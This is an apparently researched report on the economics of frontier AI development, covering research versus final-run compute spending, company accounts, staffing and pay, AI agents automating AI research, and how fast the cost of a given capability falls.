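This estimate relies on the investor documents' projections for the last quarter of the year and on a guess that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years. If it spread them over three years, development compute would come to 6 billion, and the final runs would make up about 8 per cent of it. Neither uncertainty changes the main finding, because the final runs would have to cost several times as much to make up even half of development compute.

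Denain and Wu tested whether OpenAI was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both publish most of their models. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released in a year that began one quarter later. They converted the FLOP of each final run into dollars as follows:

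$$\text{Cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP it can do in a second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumed chips, at 25 per cent utilisation and two dollars per chip per hour, would cost about 2.2 million dollars. At 5 per cent utilisation, it would cost five times as much. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of the time generating answers, so post-training can cost more than one would expect from its FLOP count.

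The companies did not disclose utilisation or the price of a chip-hour, so Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations that drew both at random from plausible ranges. Within each simulation they used the same price for all models, because they regard it as a market condition, and they did the same for utilisation. Errors in these inputs therefore don't cancel out across models, which keeps the final ranges wide. Their article puts utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but at 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The choice of range could matter a good deal for models that relied heavily on that training.

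| Company | Period of spending | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Development compute as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 billion dollars | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 million dollars | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 million dollars | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All three companies' figures in the last column are above the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for experiments. Part of the difference comes from Denain and Wu's wider count. Part may also come from the age of the evidence Cottier and colleagues relied on, all of it from 2022 or before: GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and a general account of Meta's computing. The developers of OPT-175B, for example, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

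If the true multiple is nearer ten than two, the staff share of 29 to 49 per cent is probably too high for more recent developers. Accounts from the two Chinese companies point the same way. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent 48 million dollars on staff and 142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent 72 million and 183 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up 25 and 28 per cent of the two items together, even though these staff figures cover everyone at the company and not only researchers. (The 142 million for nine months sits oddly with Denain and Wu's 141 million for a full year that includes them, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.)

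### Whether followers need fewer experiments

These shares put a rough limit on how much a follower can save by skipping experiments. If a company had known in advance everything that OpenAI learned from its experiments in 2024, it could have trained the same models for about 500 million dollars instead of 5 billion. No real follower knows that much, so actual savings would be smaller. Denain and Wu looked for companies with a clearly higher share for final runs than OpenAI's, which would be a sign of such savings, and found only MiniMax.

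Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them, which is further evidence that MiniMax learned from a leader. However, MiniMax's high share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5, which is close to OpenAI's. The true share for MiniMax's other models is higher than 12.2 per cent, because this calculation removes the Hailuo models' final runs but leaves the research for them in the total.

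Z.ai's share is low, and the true value may be even lower. Its figure for research compute covers fees to outside suppliers but not the machines it owns, so the total is probably too small. Z.ai may have learned from a leader too, since one of its models often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model could learn to do this from AI-generated text on the web.

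Data from more companies might not make this test conclusive. A follower that saves money on experiments by learning from a leader's work may spend the savings on more experiments, in the hope of catching up. The share of its spending that goes to final training runs would then look like a leader's, even though it had benefited a great deal. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same capability.

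### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, is a firmer source than leaked documents because a company can face legal action for misstating its accounts in a prospectus. The company spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from 2.33 billion a year earlier. This covers fees to cloud companies, data-centre facilities and rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The figures are therefore closer to rental prices than to the amortised costs used in the 40 million dollar figure for GPT-4.

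The total covers every use of the machines, including answering customers. Tom's Hardware took it apart as far as the filing allows.

| Anthropic's spending, in billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | 1.02 | 2.38 | Prospectus |
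| Free use of Claude | At most 0.12 | At most 0.64 | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 | Press estimate |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. If the estimate is right, at least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending went on research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, and the amount grew almost fivefold over that year. Cottier and colleagues found much slower growth for final training runs, at 2.4 times a year.

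The figure is hard to interpret because it includes "internal use." Anthropic's engineers write much of their code with Claude, and the compute for that is counted in the same row as the compute for training. Some of the growth may therefore come from employees using Claude more, but outsiders can't tell how much.

If Anthropic spent a tenth of the estimated 5.93 billion dollars on final runs, the same share of development compute as OpenAI in 2024, then the final runs for all its models cost about 600 million dollars over the six months. A single run could have cost a billion dollars only if it lasted well beyond the six months or took a larger share than OpenAI's final runs did.

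Epoch AI had estimated from reports in *The Information* that Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on research compute and 2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or 6.8 billion in total. The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on a draft of the prospectus, that puts compute and infrastructure spending for the year at 7.3 billion. Epoch AI's total was therefore only about 7 per cent too low, which makes its OpenAI estimate somewhat more credible, because that estimate relies on the same kind of leak.

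The leaked projection was less accurate for total spending. It was 9.7 billion dollars, while Daily Sabah's figures for revenue and operating loss imply about 12.7 billion. Part of the gap may be because the projection used a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation, among other things.

Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add unaudited third-quarter accounts. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 went to compute and infrastructure. Subtracting the first-half compute and infrastructure figure leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, more than for the previous six months combined.

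Anthropic did not necessarily get twice as much computing for the money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5 billion of the quarter's spending went on capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, the company normally buys 12 to 18 months ahead and turns to the short-term market when demand exceeds what it has ordered. About half of the quarter's compute bill included a premium for buying late. Estimates based on long-term prices understate what a developer will pay if it suddenly needs more compute, whether for customers or for a training run.

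Customers now cover most of these costs. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's operating expenses for that quarter at 17.5 billion dollars and its operating loss at 567 million, on revenue of 17 billion. A newcomer without customers would have to raise nearly all the money for research on this scale from investors.

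### The price of a large data centre

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 38 billion dollars up front and another 0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *Ben Cottier*, an Epoch AI page that summarises the researcher's work. Servers make up 60 per cent of the cost of owning it. The up-front cost is nearly fifty times the 800 million dollar cost of the hardware behind GPT-4, although the GPT-4 figure excludes the building.

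The amortisation formula, applied to this price, implies that a new one-gigawatt data centre would lose about a billion dollars of value in its first month if everything in it lost value as fast as chips do. Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips, so the real loss would be smaller. A run with an amortised cost of a billion dollars would therefore occupy the whole site for somewhat more than a month, or a quarter of it for several months.

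Training runs had not needed gigawatt sites when Cottier and colleagues made their estimates. The largest run in their data, Gemini Ultra, needed about 35 megawatts. But the power required for frontier runs had been growing by a factor of 2.2 each year, and at that pace one run would need a gigawatt in 2028. Epoch AI reports that several large cloud companies aim to reach a gigawatt within two years of starting construction. A developer that wanted its own site for such a run would have to commit tens of billions of dollars about two years in advance, before it had done most of the experiments it would use to decide what to train there.

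## How many people the work takes, and whether AI agents can replace them

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff grew about 2.7-fold a year while it handed most of its programming to Claude. Staff totals alone can't show whether a small team with enough AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing a program) could do the work. Hiring might slow if agents could already replace engineers, but agents could also make each engineer more productive and so more worth hiring.

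### Staff totals and author lists

The AI companies were small until recently. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 770 people at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic in late 2023, up from 85 at Anthropic at the start of that year. OpenAI plans to roughly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, but this is a target from a secondary source and much weaker evidence than the count in Anthropic's prospectus. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not report a separate headcount for Google DeepMind.

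The best-known small laboratory is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI. It had about ten employees when it raised its first billion dollars in September 2024. A team that small can raise a great deal of money if it has the right reputation, but this is little evidence of how many people it takes to develop a frontier model.

None of these totals separates researchers from sales and support staff, and commercial hiring explains part of the growth. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports that Anthropic planned to triple its international staff that year and make its applied AI team five times as large to meet customer demand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses even "researcher" broadly, for anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its computing infrastructure.

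Author lists are a second, rough measure of the staff needed for one model instead of a whole company. The 2020 GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report credits about 280 people, and the first version of Google's Gemini paper, from December 2023, lists more than 900.

These lists overstate full-time work, because many contributors spent only part of their week on the model, and the GPT-4 list includes people who tested or deployed it after others had trained it. If each contributor spent a fifth of their working week on the model, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, GPT-3 would have taken about 6 full-time equivalents and GPT-4 about 56. The true numbers are probably higher, since a core group presumably worked on little else.

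A team as small as 56 people could train GPT-4 only because OpenAI already had the software, the earlier models and access to the cluster.

### Pay for scarce researchers

Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Even divided by the larger staff it had in September, that is about $595,000 per person for six months, or $1.2 million a year. Cottier and colleagues put typical pay for the people behind the earlier models at about $330,000.

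Much of the difference is share-based pay. Personnel costs rose by about $2.6 billion from the first half of 2025, and EconoTimes reports that share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. At the end of June, the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for share awards already granted, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees, though nobody outside the company knows how unevenly the awards are distributed. Paying in shares uses no cash, but it works only if people want the shares.

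Companies will pay a few individuals far more than these averages. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta is a rival, so his figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, Meta thought very few people could do what it wanted. Experience with the largest training runs is bound to be scarce, because each developer does so few of them.

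Star researchers are paid so much partly because they are scarce and partly because they work with large compute budgets. OpenAI's development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024, so a researcher whose decisions saved 2 per cent of it would have been worth $100 million in that year alone. The same person would be worth far less to a small team with a small cluster, so that team will struggle to match the pay.

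Contrary Research quotes Dario Amodei's maxim, "Talent density beats talent mass", from a time when Anthropic had about 950 people and he had slowed hiring. The company has since added more than 4,000 people.

### How researchers and compute combine

A developer can spend its next million dollars on people or on chips. Economists describe such a choice with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. A common one is:

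$$Y = \left[aL^{r} + (1-a)C^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is labour, *C* is the compute available for research, and *a* is the weight of labour. Measuring *L* and *C* in multiples of what the developer has now makes *L*, *C* and *Y* all start at 1. The exponent *r* sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

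Suppose agents give a developer 100 times as much labour while its research compute stays the same. With *a* = 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and output is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour, *a* = 0.5 | Output with 100 times the labour, *a* = 0.25 |
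|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 10.6 |

In the top row, output has an upper limit. With *a* = 0.5, a million times the labour would still leave output just under 2, because the researchers would be waiting for experiments. In the bottom row, output keeps growing as long as labour does.

The last column is probably closer to present conditions. If a company divides its money sensibly, *a* equals labour's share of its combined spending on labour and compute. That share was about a quarter at MiniMax and Z.ai, and 26 per cent at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The Anthropic figure is only a loose match because its personnel and compute spending both cover the whole company.

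The formula also applies to a small team. Cheap agents could perhaps give it as much labour as a leading company has, but not the chips to test its ideas. With the leader's labour, a hundredth of its research compute and *a* = 0.5, the team would produce 2 per cent of the leader's output at an elasticity of 0.5, and 30 per cent at an elasticity of 2. One good insight might make up the difference at the higher elasticity, but the team would be very unlikely to close the gap at the lower one.

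Extra labour can also achieve less than expected because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter λ, the exponent applied to research output to get the rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, 30 times the output would make progress about 5.5 times as fast. Large software projects have a related problem, known as Brooks's law, in which new staff slow down the people already at work.

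### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company which minimises its costs will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The strength of this response is the elasticity σ:

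$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2 implies four times as much compute per employee, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies only about 1.4 times as much.

Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Their second version replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured as its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers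 achieve nothing without more experiments.

The estimates disagree on whether compute and labor are substitutes because they measure the price of compute differently, either per FLOP or per experiment. Wages rose over the period while the price of a FLOP fell steeply, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Spending a larger share on an input that has become relatively cheaper indicates that the two are substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming relatively more expensive, which indicates that the two are complements.

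It is hard to tell from the data whether the baseline or the experiments version is correct. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff estimates mix researchers with everyone else. Research compute is the weakest input, because Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the experiments version "could be badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the near-perfect fit of that version is partly an artefact. However, training compute made a very large difference to the baseline estimate, when it should have made none if the baseline were correct.

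The answer probably depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. They can learn a good deal, which is why scaling laws exist. Whitfill and Wu account for this with a multiplier for extrapolation. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their estimate. But agents that were better than people at designing small experiments would raise the multiplier over time, which would loosen the limit on how much labour can achieve.

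Whitfill and Wu wanted to know how easily labour can substitute for compute so they could judge whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. In their model, AI researchers add to the labour supply, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If labour and compute are substitutes, this feedback could produce explosive growth, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, it could do so only if each advance made the next one much easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to produce explosive growth.

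### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic published a measure of its own automation in September 2026. The measure uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, roughly six per employee.

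The index is a prototype with some obvious weaknesses. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The company also has a commercial interest in a high number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making the automation of AI research the core of the company's business plan. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as the result of optimistic ratings, but 26 per cent could easily be far from the true figure.

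OpenAI's figures are more direct, because they come from records of use. The median researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Over 250 working days, this would come to $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for a researcher at the bottom of the top tenth. The median figure is nearly half of the typical pay in the estimates by Cottier and colleagues. In total, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that a person worked, but an agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a researcher does.

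Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last, because about another year of it, or twelve more doublings, would raise the median researcher's spending to about $2.5 million a day, while Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Much of the recent growth may also have been a single jump. The developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's chart is level at around $150 a day from June into July and then climbs steeply. He guesses that the climb began just after staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

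The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, gives an idea of how much work by AI agents one person can now supervise. A port reproduces an existing program in a new language or for a new system. With one engineer in charge, agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, faster than any engineer could have read them. But porting is among the tasks best suited to agents, because the old program defines what the new one has to do and gives the agents something to check their work against. A new training method has no such reference, and the only way to find out whether it works is usually to train a model with it.

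### Where the work still waits for people and chips

Anthropic's engineers each contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Lines of code are a poor measure of work, and agents may write longer programs than people do. Even so, the gap is so wide that something other than the amount of code written must be holding the research back.

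Human attention may be one limit on how much AI agents can speed up the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It links this to Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the remaining part takes. If agents did 90 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go ten times as fast.

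At OpenAI, when agents succeeded at tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention over half the time. OpenAI also found that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still choose the priorities and judge the results. But agents seem to have reduced the need for human technical support. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

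Compute is the other candidate, and some evidence for it comes from August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but researchers quickly moved other models onto the idle chips, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. This is consistent with labour and compute being complements, but it would also happen at any company where chips are scarce, so it doesn't establish the elasticity of substitution between them.

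Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put these limits into one model. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips from outside, and arrive at this condition:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, so it measures how much research improves algorithms. The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1 per cent more capable. The third is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The terms multiply because they form a loop, in which better algorithms make better models, which help to find better algorithms. If any term is close to zero, the loop cannot sustain itself.

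Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. Epoch AI scores Astra at 166 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. At 9 per cent a point, that four-point gain would make research about 1.4 times as productive, compared with the 1.7 times or so needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

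Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. The estimate of 9 per cent relies on reports of how much agents speed up engineers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has doubts about such reports, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys. The threshold depends on growth rates for which outside estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold, and they found no data on how much compute companies use to run agents for research. They also call the results of Whitfill and Wu, two of their co-authors, inconclusive.

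Their estimate has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They expect any acceleration might come in spurts. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that cost the same, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduced its cost to nothing, the run would still cost half as much as before, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other step. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is even more cautious about what anyone can conclude, because the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

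### Small teams with large bills

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For 100 people to match 10,000, agents would have to do 99 per cent of the work. By Anthropic's index, agents led about a quarter of the work in August, with a person still supervising them.

One very small team has already used a large number of agents, though not to build a frontier model. Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, runs the open-source agent OpenClaw with a team of three. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that they ran 100 coding agents for 30 days to review changes, look for security flaws and write fixes. The project needed few people because OpenAI, which has a great deal of compute, covered the $1.3 million cost. That is over $430,000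 per person in one month, more than the yearly pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a researcher. A slower setting would have cut the bill to about $300,000, still several times what three well-paid engineers earn in a month.

In a small team like this one, agents move spending from pay to compute. The accounts of Anthropic, a large company, do not yet show the same shift. Its personnel costs grew almost sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute costs grew less than fourfold, so personnel rose from 19 to 26 per cent of the two combined. Compute's share of all operating expenses has barely changed. It was 58 per cent in 2025 (based on the figures in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*), about 53 per cent in the first half of 2026 and about 57 per cent in the third quarter.

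Some of this comes from the share price, because share awards cost more on paper when a company's value rises. Revenue from Claude also lets Anthropic expand everything at once, including its sales force. But if agents were already replacing its staff on a large scale, it would be odd for the company to employ over five times as many people as it did less than two years earlier.

So far, AI agents have not made small teams sufficient for frontier work. They have greatly reduced the number of people needed to write a given amount of software, which helps a small team that can pay for them. But the team would still have to buy compute for its experiments, and its agents would use some of the same chips. Larger competitors can run similar agents, and they have thousands of employees to direct them and customer revenue to pay for the chips. A small team would gain most if labour turned out to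 be a close substitute for compute, because its agents could then make up for many of the experiments it can't afford.

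## How fast the cost of reaching a given capability falls

A small team that can't afford a frontier training run today could wait until the same capability costs less. The cost falls as chips, training methods and data improve, and as followers learn from the leader's work. Estimates of how much the necessary compute falls each year range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, mostly because they measure different things. Depending on which estimate applies, the team's wait could be four years or one.

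### Where the savings come from

Cheaper chips contribute the least to the fall in cost. To calculate depreciation, Cottier and colleagues used a trend in which AI chips do about 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed training run would take about 14 years to fall by a factor of 100. Shortages can temporarily cancel this saving, as when Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity in 2026.

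Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

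The switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved proportionally more compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels. They extrapolated these figures a long way, from networks with at most 29 million parameters. If the estimates are roughly right, a developer with a large cluster gains much more from the same invention than one with a small cluster.

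Better data may matter even more than better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its author's own views, points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart but don't look very different as algorithms. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it, adjust the mixture and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. This saves compute, but OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

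Followers can read about many of these improvements. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the design of its V3 model in 2024 and the training method of its reasoning model, R1, in 2025. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun suggests that R1 may have inspired nearly all the reinforcement learning work on language models that year.

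Distillation can save a great deal of money, at least for the developer of the student model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and was trained with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The teacher had to be trained first, so the two models together cost more than the teacher alone.

A follower can skip most of the training if another developer has released its model's weights. The Llama-SEA-LION project trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model further, mainly to improve it in Southeast Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), this took about 76,000 chip-hours, whereas Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took about 6 million. But adapting a model to new languages doesn't necessarily make it more capable in general.

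### Three estimates of the yearly fall

The most cited estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about 3-fold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting standard collections of text. The paper fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more over time. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from better post-training.

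It also assumes that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale and related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

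$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The estimate of *k* comes from families of models, each trained by one developer in the same way at different sizes, which separates the effect of compute from that of methods and data. There was enough data for three families, all Meta's Llama models. The average *k* was 0.168 and Δ*b* was 0.297, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

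Because *k* is in the exponent, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. The first two Llama families imply that methods improved 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year, where 1-fold means no improvement.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who posted *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in December 2025. He picked a series of benchmark scores and, for each one, found the model that first reached it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line to these models to estimate how quickly the compute fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

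| Estimate | What falls | Models covered | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a given loss | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability, leaving out distilled models | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Scher | Compute of the cheapest model to reach a given score, distillation allowed | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |

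Scher measures catch-up, the fall in the cost of a capability after someone first reaches it. His figures include whatever followers save by learning from the leader. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability that better methods would bring if compute stayed the same. It is harder to measure because it depends on the result of a training run that nobody carried out. Catch-up is the relevant measure for a small team deciding how long to wait.

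The catch-up figures are noisy, however, with rates for individual scores ranging from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold rate is measured from Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but Scher notes that training did not become ten times as efficient in that week. The median of 16 is less sensitive to such cases than the average.

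Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the 2025 paper, objected in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were driving the result. Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the average was 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thinks the method overstates catch-up, because newer models may do better on benchmarks if their developers trained for the benchmarks or test questions leaked into the data, and because many newer models use extra compute to answer. But he agrees that 3-fold is too low for catch-up. Scher's central guess was that the compute needed for a given score would fall 20-fold in the following year, and Shah's was about 13-fold.

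A researcher who worked on the 2024 paper estimates in the newsletter article that overall progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

### From 100 million dollars to one million

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* each year and the price of compute stays the same, it will cost $1 million after ln 100 / ln *r* years.

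| Yearly fall in compute | Years until the run costs one million dollars | Years if computing also gets 1.4 times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 |

These times apply only to the final training run, not to salaries or experiments. They also depend on the rate staying the same as the run gets smaller, which Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt. They estimate that for very small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in about a decade, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware. A million-dollar run is much larger than that, but if gains are smaller for smaller runs, the last part of the fall in cost will take longer than the first.

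### The price of use

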